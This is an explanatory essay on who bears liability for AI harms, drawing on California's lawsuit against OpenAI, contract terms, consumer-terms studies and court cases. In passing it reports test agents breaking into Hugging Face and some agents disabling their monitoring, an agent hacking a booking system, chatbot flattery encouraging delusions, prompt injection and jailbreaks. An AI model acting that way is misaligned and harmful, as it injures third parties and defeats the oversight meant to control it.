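OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI has described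 more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring.

Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on November 22 (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The court had not ruled on them by early December.

### Does one firm make the test simple?

The hardest question in the earlier examples was how to divide responsibility among developer, deployer and user. Yao argues that even if AI failures are foreseeable in general, a court still has to decide which of several parties should have prevented a particular one. That question is settled in this case because OpenAI held all three roles. It trained the models, built the test environment and set the task.

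Hugging Face could have taken precautions too, but it was badly placed to do so. It didn't know that OpenAI was running the tests, and OpenAI said its agents had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. A company can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about, but it can limit the damage by separating its systems and watching for intruders, and Hugging Face did detect the attack before OpenAI did.

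Hand's formula can help estimate how much OpenAI should have spent. Suppose a team of five could watch the tests day and night for $1.5 million a year. OpenAI would be careless not to employ them if they would prevent a $15 million attack more than once every ten years. The team would need independent records, because OpenAI reported in October that some of its agents had been able to disable monitoring.

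Better isolation may also slow research or make some tests less realistic. A developer can have a good reason to test a model without its usual safeguards, because it needs to know what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. But removing the safeguards makes careful isolation and monitoring much more valuable.

OpenAI's point that its rivals face the same problem has limited force under Hand's formula, which does not include competitors' conduct. If every major laboratory had identified the problem, the risk was also easier to foresee. OpenAI's point is a better argument for holding its rivals to the same standard, so that none of them gains by testing less carefully.

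Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide how much isolation was enough. But OpenAI might then run too few tests, because it would pay for all the damage while the public shared the benefit of learning what a model can do before release. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence while the industry's standards of care are still emerging.

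### Should the public pay to protect itself?

Bonta argues that governments, businesses and members of the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is partly a claim about what people owe each other, like the view that a railway should pay for damage because its sparks caused it. Coase would have asked how much each side's precautions cost.

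The costs here probably favour Bonta's answer. If 100,000 organisations each spent an extra $5,000 on security, the total would be $500 million, compared with $200 million if ten AI companies each spent $20 million on isolation and monitoring. The AI companies would also contain the danger at its source, while each organisation would have to guard against attacks that might come from anywhere.

Organisations need good security anyway, because human criminals attack them too, so only part of the $500 million should count as a cost of AI testing. If only $1,000 of each organisation's $5,000 were due to the tests, the public's total would fall to $100 million, half of what the AI companies would spend. The comparison then depends on how much harm each set of precautions prevents. Ordinary security did not keep the agents out of Hugging Face, a technology company that presumably takes more care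 than most. This suggests that the public would have to spend a lot more to get the same protection.

California is asking for court orders to end the alleged unlawful practices and the danger to the public, which it calls a public nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. The maximum penalty would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, and $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million users misled about safety.

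The orders could matter more than the penalties because they would require OpenAI to take precautions whether or not another attack followed, much like the fines for carelessness that Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa preferred. But the court would have to decide which precautions are worth requiring and revise them as the models improve. To do that, it would need a full record of what went wrong in the 80 or so incidents, which Bonta says OpenAI has refused to provide.

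## How contracts divide the risk

The California court will have to decide what OpenAI owes the public, but developers, deployers and users who argue over a loss among themselves usually start from contracts they have already accepted. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology, concluded that contract will generally be the main way to allocate liability within an AI supply chain, according to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* likewise advises firms in the chain to treat negligence claims against each other as a fallback.

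These contracts are a way to test Coase's reasoning. It implies that, if bargaining costs little, a developer and its customer will assign each risk to whichever of them can avoid it more cheaply.

### Four clauses in a pharmacy's contract

If the pharmacy chain builds its assistant on Claude under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, who pays for a failure depends mainly on a warranty disclaimer, a usage policy, two indemnities and a liability cap.

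A warranty is a promise about quality, and a disclaimer removes warranties that the law might otherwise imply in a sale. Anthropic supplies its services and outputs "as is", without promising that they are accurate or fit for a particular purpose. If the assistant misstates a dose, the pharmacy can't claim a breach of contract just because the answer was wrong. The pharmacy must judge whether outputs suit its business and when a person should review them, and it must warn its customers to check factual claims.

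OpenAI promised slightly more in the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement for businesses, where it warranted that the service would match its documentation in all material respects. If a developer's documentation gave a failure rate for a particular task, a similar warranty might let the customer hold the developer to that rate.

The usage policy lists what nobody may do with the model. The pharmacy must follow the policy and ensure that its customers do too, and Anthropic may suspend the pharmacy's access if it reasonably believes that the pharmacy or any of its customers is breaking it. Under the 2025 OpenAI agreement, OpenAI could first ask the business to suspend the offending user. The risk of losing its assistant gives the pharmacy a reason to watch for misuse, including by anonymous jailbreakers who may not fear a lawsuit. Enforcing the policy this way costs the developer very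 little because it doesn't have to go to court.

An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from specified claims. Anthropic will defend a paying customer against claims that the service or its outputs violate intellectual property rights, and will pay any judgment. The customer makes a similar promise to Anthropic for claims over the data the customer supplies and over uses by the customer or its users that break the policy.

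Anthropic's terms cap what either party can recover from the other at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. They also rule out claims for lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses. Neither limit applies to the indemnities.

The clauses matter most in combination. Suppose a customer jailbreaks the pharmacy's assistant, in breach of the usage policy, and gets instructions for misusing a medicine. Someone dies, and the family wins $3 million from Anthropic. The pharmacy has promised to cover all of it, except to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own violation of the law or breach of contract. If the family sues the pharmacy instead, and the pharmacy blames a weak classifier, it can recover from Anthropic at most a year's fees.

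The 2025 OpenAI agreement went further by making the customer cover claims related to any application it built, even if nobody had broken the rules. But it was more generous in that its liability cap did not protect a grossly negligent party. Anthropic's cap has no such exception, though it applies only as far as the law allows.

The pharmacy could try to pass the risk on by disclaiming liability to its own customers. If that fails, patients can sue it and the developer will not reimburse it. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* calls businesses in this position the "squeezed middle".

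### The risk that developers accept

Copyright is the clearest case of a developer taking on a large risk. This allocation makes sense on cost grounds because the developer chose the training data, which customers can't inspect, and one decision about that data protects every customer.

The exceptions mostly follow the same logic. Anthropic does not cover claims that arise from the customer's own inputs or from its changes to an output. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, business customers lose the indemnity if they disabled, ignored or did not use the relevant filters and safety features, or if they knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. Switching on a filter costs the customer almost nothing, so it is reasonable to make the indemnity depend on it.

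Contracts protect business customers much less when an agent does something nobody authorised, such as sending wrong orders to suppliers, rejecting job applicants unfairly or misleading a firm's customers. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) warns that standard indemnities do not typically cover claims from people harmed in these ways, which generally leaves the business customer with no clear way to recover the cost. Insurance may not cover it either, and Honigman's *AI insurance gap* says the AI supplier's indemnity is often the business customer's "sole source of recovery".

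OpenAI's November terms now explicitly cover "dots", its name for a kind of agent, and make users "responsible for actions they take". Users must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates these duties to September 30, 2026.

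By the earlier figures, a user who carefully read 100 requests a day would spend about $3,000 worth of time a year, and one who read only the five riskiest would spend about $900 worth. A $20-a-month subscription costs $240 a year, so the duty to supervise may be the user's largest cost.

OpenAI's clause refers to what an agent does on the user's behalf. A user could argue that an agent which abandons its task, as in Yao's autonomous drift, is no longer acting on the user's behalf. The argument would be much weaker for the Davos sponsorship, where the agent was pursuing what its user had asked for.

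### What consumers accept

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek for users in the EU, using 21 documents archived on November 6, 2025. Two people read each service's terms and answered 59 questions, such as who was liable for outputs. Their answers differed 86 times, and in 57 of those cases only one reader had found anything relevant. An adjudicator with experience of legal terms settled the differences. Ordinary users are unlikely to understand what they accept if trained readers with a checklist miss this much.

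None of the six companies promised any level of accuracy, performance or stability. All disclaimed warranties and could change the service without notice. Each made users solely responsible for keeping inputs and outputs within its rules, and liable for complaints from third parties, but none explained how users could control what the model produces.

Pandit and colleagues object that this gives users a duty they can't carry out. An output depends on the user's message, but also on the model, the system prompt and filters that the user can't see. A user who gets a forbidden output can only change the message and hope for a better result. They cite the social network X. After people used its Grok model to produce child sexual abuse material, X maintained that only users were responsible.

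Their objection is strongest for failures that the user did not ask for. Someone who reads a flattering answer, or whose assistant obeys a hidden instruction in an email, had little control over the output, unlike someone who spent an evening on a jailbreak. The terms treat these users alike, although the jailbreaker could have prevented the failure far more easily.

Lilian Edwards and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2025 study of 13 providers, according to Pandit and colleagues. The providers unconditionally assigned users the risk of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content. Edwards and colleagues thought providers were starting to present themselves as neutral intermediaries, like websites that host other people's posts. The comparison understates the providers' role, because their models generate the answers rather than host what users write.

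The Loyal Agents project, which studies what AI agents owe their users, surveyed the terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. It found that all four make users bear the risk of relying on outputs and of their own actions, and that paying for a subscription made no material difference. The table shows the limits on what a user can recover. The figures for Gemini and Grok come from that survey, the one for ChatGPT from ConductAtlas, and the one for Claude from Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). The last two columns assume the higher limit applies in each case.

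| Service | Limit on the company's liability | Free user | After a year at $20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Six months' payments or $100 | $100 | $120 |
| ChatGPT | 12 months' payments or $100 | $100 | $240 |
| Gemini | 12 months' fees or $200 | $200 | $240 |
| Grok | Fees paid or $100 | $100 | $240 |

Heyneman's Davos bill of nearly €4,000 is many times larger than any of these limits. A Claude user might not recover even $120, because Anthropic first excludes liability for both direct and indirect losses, as far as the law permits. Anthropic also makes users responsible for their agents' actions, while warning that those actions may not "operate as you intended".

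The user's promise to indemnify Anthropic has no stated limit. If the agent in the fitness class case had run under these terms and the booking company had sued Anthropic for $50,000, the user would have had to cover the claim. Consumer law may override some of these clauses. American courts have refused to enforce indemnities that would shift certain statutory duties (PLUS, 2026).

There is a good economic reason to limit liability. Suppose a subscriber who pays $240 a year has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $400, so a developer that covered it would lose money on that subscriber even if the service cost nothing to run. It would have to raise the price for everyone or refuse customers with a lot at stake. But this does not explain why the limit should be $120 rather than $5,000, which would have covered the Davos loss.

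### An unreliable 88%

Writers on AI contracts often repeat that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability. The figure appears to have spread from a March 2025 guide, Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*. State of AI, a statistics website, credits it to the contract-data company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre. The website lists the figure in a table as highly credible, but doesn't give the number of contracts behind it or explain how they were selected. The same table wrongly lists Anthropic's liability cap for consumers as its cap for commercial customers.

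Caps are clearly common, but without details of the sample, it is unclear whether 88% describes the whole market or one company's database. Even an exact percentage would be weak evidence about incentives, because it counts a $100 cap the same as a $10 million cap.

### A $50,000 contract and a $2 million loss

Suppose a retailer pays $50,000 a year for an agent that sets prices. The agent misprices a range of products, and the retailer loses $2 million before anyone notices. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, the retailer can recover at most $50,000 and bears the other $1.95 million. It may recover nothing, because suppliers typically exclude liability for lost profits, and Clifford Chance gives a mispriced product as an example of how an agent might cause such losses.

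Whether the cap is a bad rule depends on who could have prevented the loss. Suppose 1,000 retailers have this contract and each has a 1% chance of such a loss every year, for an expected total of $20 million. The developer could halve the chance by spending $3 million a year on better training, which would prevent $10 million a year in expected losses. But even if no exclusion applies, the developer expects to pay only $500,000 a year in claims, so the training would save it just $250,000.

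By Coase's reasoning, the retailers should pay for the $3 million training themselves. Each would gain $9,750 from it, so at least 308 of them would have to contribute their entire gain, and each would prefer to let the others pay. A single retailer could instead negotiate a $2 million cap for itself. The developer would probably charge that retailer more to cover the risk, but it still wouldn't pay for the training to save about $260,000 in claims. The cap would insure the retailer without making the agent safer.

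The developer has a reason to act if

number of customers × cut in the chance of a loss × cap > cost of the training.

With these figures, the cap would have to exceed $600,000, or 12 years' fees, in all 1,000 contracts. If the developer passed on its costs, each retailer would pay about $5,500 more a year and expect to lose $12,500 less. It would still bear $1.4 million of a $2 million loss.

Now suppose each retailer could pay $1,000 a year to have a manager approve large price changes, cutting the loss from any mistake to $200,000. The 1,000 retailers would together spend $1 million to save $18 million, and the developer's training would no longer be worth its cost. The one-year cap works well in this case because it leaves the retailer with most of the loss, and so with a good reason to pay the manager.

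### Do the contracts match the cheapest preventer?

The table lists the preventers identified in the earlier examples and shows whether the standard terms leave the loss with the developer or its customers. It ignores the small amount that a customer can recover under the cap.

| Risk | Who can prevent it most cheaply | Who bears it under standard terms |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright claims over training data | Developer | Developer, for business customers |
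| Dishonest early refills | Deployer | Deployer |
| Instructions for a nerve agent | Developer, since damages rarely deter the user | Deployer or user |
| A general tendency to flatter | Developer | Deployer or user |
| Prompt injection | Developer for the success rate, deployer for the loss within reach | Deployer or user |
| Agent overreach | Developer for the model, deployer for permissions | Deployer or user |

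Coase's prediction holds for copyright and early refills, fails for nerve agents and flattery, and is half right for the other two. A developer that doesn't bear a loss may still prevent it to protect its reputation or to win customers who compare test results. Published attack rates give customers some basis for comparing developers on prompt injection, but customers have much less information about flattery.

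### Are customers simply better at prevention?

The most charitable explanation for why contracts leave customers with the losses is that customers can often prevent them at lower cost than developers can. OpenAI's agent terms begin by stating that users decide what access, authority and instructions to give. And if a developer charged a law firm and a builder the same price to cover their losses, the builder would be paying for the law firm's risk.

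This explanation would be more convincing if the contracts gave customers the means to prevent harm. Clifford Chance warns that customers may have no contractual right to see an agent's logs, to suspend or override it in real time, or to get the supplier's help with an investigation. A customer that can't stop its own agent is poorly placed to prevent the harm it causes. Pandit and colleagues found that Mistral's terms even barred customers from reporting serious incidents to an authority unless AI law required it, which could keep other customers from learning about a risk they bear.

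The treatment of copyright is also evidence against the idea that contracts place risk on whoever can prevent the failure most cheaply. The developer controls the training data no matter who uses the model. Yet Anthropic's indemnity appears in its commercial terms, and even people who pay for Claude Pro fall under its consumer terms. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that such protection generally does not extend to users of free versions. Since the developer is the cheapest preventer in every case, the difference must come from what the customer pays or can demand.

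### Bargaining power and information

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who are often less powerful and not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee wants to make those best able to prevent harm responsible for it, which is close to the least-cost avoider test. Its description of deployers fits a small shop using an assistant bought online better than it fits a bank that decides which accounts an agent can reach.

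English law lets companies divide the risk as they choose, according to the taskforce's statement. Whittaker adds that how negotiations work in practice is a different issue, and refers readers to *Risky Business*, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The law firm Clifford Chance advises that customers paying substantial sums may obtain broader indemnities, higher caps and rights to audit the system, while buyers of off-the-shelf tools may get no choice. The firm expects suppliers to offer more as adoption grows, as they did with earlier online software.

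Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use ‘requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation’* says liability terms in financial services have long been "hard-negotiated", and suggests that a supplier's use of AI may sometimes justify stronger protection for the customer.

Large customers may get better terms because they have more bargaining power, but the cost of negotiating would produce the same pattern. In the retail example, the higher cap would leave each retailer $7,000 a year better off after the price increase. If lawyers charged $10,000 a year to negotiate and check it, the retailer would be better off accepting the standard terms, though the same fee would be trivial in a $20 million contract.

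Power alone is also an incomplete explanation, because a powerful seller usually does better by offering terms customers value and charging for them. If a retailer would pay $12,500 for protection that costs the developer $5,500, the developer gives up as much as $7,000 in profit by refusing to sell it. The developer has much less to gain from selling it if the retailer doesn't know the protection is worth $12,500. Early findings from a British government review, reported in Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation*, suggest that business users may be taking on risks they don't fully understand. Lack of information therefore seems to explain more than power does, at least for smaller customers. It probably explains most of the problem for consumers, who rarely read the terms.

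### People who never signed

Even contracts between well-informed companies with equal bargaining power could prevent too little harm, because many of the people harmed are not parties to them. Jane Doe had no say in OpenAI's agreement with the man who stalked her, and the software maintainer had no say in the terms for the agent that attacked him.

Suppose a developer and a deployer could together spend $30,000 to prevent $100,000 of harm to strangers. Many victims never find out which system harmed them or can't prove it, so the two companies expect to pay only $10,000 in damages. They will skip the precaution, since it costs them $20,000 more than it saves them. The indemnity they negotiate only determines which company pays the $10,000.

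This is consistent with Coase's prediction, which concerns people who can bargain, so an efficient contract between two companies can still be bad for everybody else. Under Anthropic's standard terms, a customer has to reimburse Anthropic without limit if misuse by the customer's users leads to a successful claim. That gives the customer a strong reason to prevent misuse when the victims are likely to sue, but almost no reason to protect victims who can't. Rewording the indemnity would not change that, because nobody claims the missing $90,000 from either company.

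## How courts and statutes divide the risk

A contract between a developer and a deployer can't take away the claims of someone who never signed it. That person relies on statutes and on tort law, which covers compensation for harm outside a contract. Most tort claims are for negligence, but a special branch of tort law deals with defective products. A legislature can change the rules for either, or require companies to take precautions before anyone gets hurt.

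### A chatbot app as a defective product

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI, an app for chatting with characters played by a language model. He became deeply attached to a character based on a *Game of Thrones* queen, and in February 2024 he died by suicide shortly after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which built the model and ran the app, along with its two founders and Google.

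His parents took him to a therapist when he became withdrawn, and later confiscated his phone. But the therapist didn't know about the app and thought social media was the cause. Garcia says she would have stopped him from using the app if she had known the danger.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on which of Garcia's claims could go ahead. At that stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. For negligence, Garcia needed to show that the company owed her son a duty of care. Conway found no legal authority for treating the company like a hospital, which owes a duty to the patients in its custody. But under Florida law, a party that creates a foreseeable risk to others also owes a duty if it can control that risk, and Garcia's allegations met that test.

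Control also matters to the least-cost avoider test, because a party that doesn't control a risk can't prevent it cheaply. But several parties may control parts of the same risk, and the Florida rule can impose a duty on all of them regardless of whose precaution costs least.

The company also argued that product liability did not apply because its app was a service. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia could therefore complain that the app did not check ages, had no way to report problems and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway drew on a Florida case in which a court treated Lyft's app as a product after it allegedly distracted a driver who hit somebody.

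This distinction works well for an age check, or for a confirmation step before an agent spends money, but it is harder to apply to sycophancy. A sentence telling a user that his delusion is true is expression, but the reward signal that made the model likely to write it was a design choice. The people suing OpenAI over GPT-4o's validation will have a stronger product claim if courts look at how the developer trained the model as well as what the model wrote.

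The defendants' main argument was that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output. Conway let them rely on users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a language model's output is speech. If a higher court ruled that it is speech, claims about a chatbot's words would become much harder to win, but claims about missing age checks might survive.

This case won't produce that ruling, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related ones, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). No jury heard the evidence, and one trial judge's early order does not bind other courts. On Garcia's account, though, she sued the company best placed to prevent the harm. It could have checked users' ages for perhaps $2 each, while the boy's parents and therapist didn't know what to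 look for.

### How far up the chain can a claim reach?

Character Technologies' founders worked on language models at Google before leaving to start the company, and Google supplied it with computing. Conway said Garcia could not rely only on showing that the app used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that the app could not have existed without the tailored computing services Google supplied. Conway allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component supplier to proceed. In Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide of Son* (2025), a Google spokesperson said the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not made any part of the app.

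The distinction in Conway makes sense on cost grounds. A company that publishes research does not know who will use it, while one that helps a particular customer build a product can see the product and ask for safeguards.

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) argues that the original developer should often be responsible for what others do with its model. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, a US Supreme Court case in which workers fell ill after other manufacturers' asbestos parts were added to turbines sold without them. The court held that the turbine maker could have a duty to warn, because it would often be in a better position to do so than the maker of the parts. Sharkey reads this as a search for the cheapest cost avoider. She suggests that the maker of an image generator might likewise have to warn people or add safeguards once it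 learns that others are fine-tuning its model on child abuse material.

The case offers only limited support for this argument, because the court was applying maritime law and imposed the duty only for products that require the dangerous part. A turbine that needs asbestos insulation is dangerous in its ordinary use, but an image generator works well without abusive training data. The argument fits ordinary fine-tuning better, at least where a developer recommends it and knows that it weakens refusals.

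Sharkey's broader argument for product liability is that it focuses on the product, which a court can examine, rather than on the developer's often opaque practices. It also lets a court impose duties that continue after the sale, so a developer could not test a model once, record the results and ignore the risks that appeared when people started using it.

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) also wants developers to bear most of the responsibility. He calls them the "least cost avoider" because they choose the data, design and safeguards and can spread the cost through prices. But he doubts that existing product liability is strict enough. American law holds manufacturers strictly liable for manufacturing defects, where one item differs from its intended design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. For design defects, most courts weigh the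 design's risks against its benefits, which is close to Hand's formula. A model's mistakes usually come from its training, so courts are likely to treat them as design defects.

Herbosch would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, making the developer strictly liable for the results. That seems right if a batch of mislabelled medical records got into the data in breach of the developer's own standards. It is less convincing for sycophancy, because the developer collected the ratings it meant to collect and the plan itself was faulty.

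### Proving that somebody was careless

Ramakrishnan thinks courts should rely mainly on negligence. Product liability generally requires someone to sell or distribute a product, so it may not cover stolen models, some open-weight releases or a developer's own experiments. For example, OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face and had not sold them to anyone. Negligence applies to any activity that creates a foreseeable risk of injury. It also lets courts consider a model's benefits to people who never pay for it, which matters if strict liability would lead a developer to refuse the researcher's $5 question.

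A victim's case is hard to prove because it requires showing what the developer should have done differently, and most people who understand the training work for AI companies or used to. Ramakrishnan notes that outside testers often depend on the same companies for access to models, which gives them a reason not to testify against those companies.

Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine", borrowed from product liability. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the victim could take the case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. The jury could find for the victim but would not have to. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. He suggests that courts define a malfunction by asking either whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a crime or an intentional wrong, or whether the model violated a clear expectation of safety.

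This would work well in the case of the agent that allegedly hacked a booking system to get its user into a fitness class. It would also help the family of someone whose delusions a chatbot had plainly encouraged, which is one of Ramakrishnan's examples. It is less suitable for prompt injection, because an assistant that sends a firm's invoices to a thief has malfunctioned by either definition, however careful its developer was. A court would learn more by comparing the model's attack success rate with competing models' rates.

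A developer's carelessness may not have caused a particular injury. Suppose a carefully trained model gives harmful advice to 2 users in 10,000 and a carelessly trained one to 3 in 10,000. Careful training would have spared one in three of the careless model's victims, but nobody can tell which one. Courts usually ask whether carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. For each victim the chance is only one in three, so all three would lose.

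Herbosch suggests adapting a medical malpractice rule called "loss of chance", under which the victim receives the total loss multiplied by the probability that carelessness caused it. If each victim lost $90,000 and that probability was one in three, each would recover $30,000. The developer would pay $90,000 for every three victims, which equals the harm its carelessness caused. The court would need the error rates with and without the carelessness, but the developer may already have them from its own tests.

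Negligence law also leaves many losses uncompensated, however strong the evidence. American courts impose a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in limited circumstances. In Ramakrishnan's example, a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a consumer, and under current negligence law nobody may have to pay. He also doesn't think courts can solve this by making the developer answer for the model as an employer answers for an employee, because that would raise conceptual problems and miss others who might be at fault, such as a testing firm that did its job badly.

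He would instead require developers to take care not to release agents that commit fraud and similar wrongs. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing emotional distress, because it could make a developer liable for retiring a model that people had grown attached to. The narrower duty is a sensible extension, but it might not have helped Sebastian Heyneman with the Davos bill, since his agent made an expensive promise rather than defrauding him.

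### When the business blames its software

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket after his grandmother's death and apply for the bereavement discount later. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow this. Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which awarded him about C$812 in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement on which somebody reasonably relied. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

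Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have trusted one part of the website more than another. Leaving passengers to check would also cost more than having the airline do it. If 10,000 passengers each spent five minutes checking, at $30 an hour, their time would be worth $25,000. An employee on $50 an hour could spend a day comparing the chatbot's answers with the airline's fare rules for $400. The airline, which was held liable, could therefore probably have prevented the error most cheaply. Moffatt's loss was purely financial, which misrepresentation claims can cover although most negligence claims can't.

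In October 2025, California enacted AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under this law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law's sponsor called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in a statement from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

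The law covers developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users alike, and does not divide liability among them. The victim still has to establish a claim, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The developer of the agent in the fitness class case couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent had decided to hack the system, but it could argue that the hack was unforeseeable. Developers' own published tests of misbehaving agents now make that argument difficult.

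California's general negligence rule, set out in the state Senate Judiciary Committee's review of the bill, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that victims brought the injury on themselves. If a patient ignored a clear warning and a jury thought that was 20% of the cause, a $1 million award would fall to $800,000. The company would still have a strong reason to take care, and patients would have a reason to read warnings.

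Software vendors argue instead that the customer made the decision. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. In *Mobley v. Workday*, federal judge Rita Lin ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable under discrimination law as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of screening out candidates. In 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminated, which Workday denies.

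Discrimination statutes cover lost jobs and pay, which ordinary negligence law tends to leave out. Holding the vendor responsible also makes sense because it has enough data to detect a disparity that a single employer could not. Suppose the software rejects 84% of older applicants and 80% of younger ones. An employer with 100 applicants in each group would see a gap of five points or more about a third of the time by chance alone, so it could not tell whether a gap came from the software. A vendor with 100,000 in each group would see the four-point gap clearly. But the employer is better placed to notice that a screening question has nothing to do with the job.

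### Users who know the risk

Herbosch objects to holding only the developer liable when a doctor uses a tool with full knowledge of its error rate, or when someone replaces a lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings. He thinks users' responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed choice. In his longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), he contrasts a driver who has some control over the risk because they chose an autonomous car with a hospital patient who has no control and doesn't know that AI played a part in their treatment.

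This is close to the result of the economic models discussed earlier, in which making users liable works well if they know how accurate the system is. But a user who reads that a chatbot "can make mistakes" still doesn't know how often it makes them. Since such a warning costs the developer almost nothing, a court that gave it much weight would encourage developers to add warnings rather than improve their models. A warning that the model misstates one dose in 200 would be much better grounds for blaming the user.

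Herbosch also argues that society should sometimes bear part of the cost, because early use of an AI system can produce improvements that benefit people who never paid for it. For example, an autonomous car that learns from its early trips may prevent accidents years later. This is as much a reason for a subsidy as for lower liability, and a subsidy would support the technology without leaving an injured pedestrian to pay for it.

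### English law on bad actors and careless users

England has had very few cases about harm from AI. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding legal statement by six barristers (Lavy, Munden and colleagues) that predicts how English courts would decide such cases. Its main conclusion, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), is that existing law is sufficient without a separate liability regime for AI.

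The taskforce thinks the developer, the deployer or both are highly likely to be liable for harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes this passage and adds that much depends on the system's abilities and on how closely someone supervised it or should have. The rule fits agent overreach fairly well, since the developer can improve the model and the deployer can limit its permissions, but it does not settle how they should share the loss.

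The taskforce is much more protective of developers and deployers when a bad actor misuses a system. It considers them unlikely to be liable unless the system was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for them to be liable. The taskforce compares the developer of a general-purpose model to a knife manufacturer who knows that some customers will commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage.

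The comparison also overlooks how much legitimate use prevention would block. A manufacturer can't make a kitchen knife that cuts only vegetables, but a developer can block most requests for nerve-agent instructions while refusing very few ordinary ones. Since the developer can prevent this misuse more cheaply than anyone else whom liability can influence, the model's wide range of uses is no reason to excuse the developer. English courts could reach this result through the exception for companies that could and should have prevented the misuse, and they have some precedent for doing so. In 2021, the Court of Appeal allowed a claim to proceed against a shipbroker that had sold a ship for scrap, knowing it would probably go to a dangerous breaking yard in Bangladesh.

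The taskforce's caution works better for the pharmacy's dishonest early refills, which look to the developer like any other request. The taskforce distinguishes general-purpose developers from the makers of narrow tools. The maker of a tool that reads medical scans may owe a duty of care if it should have known that the tool made harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot. The developer of the underlying model is unlikely to owe one for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. The firm that chose a particular use is therefore responsible for testing it, and can usually do so at the lowest cost.

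Whittaker reports that careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. When a careless user is also the victim, a court can reduce the damages. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI system's route despite knowing about serious hazards that another route would avoid. The court can never reduce the damages to zero, so the developer still has some reason to fix the system.

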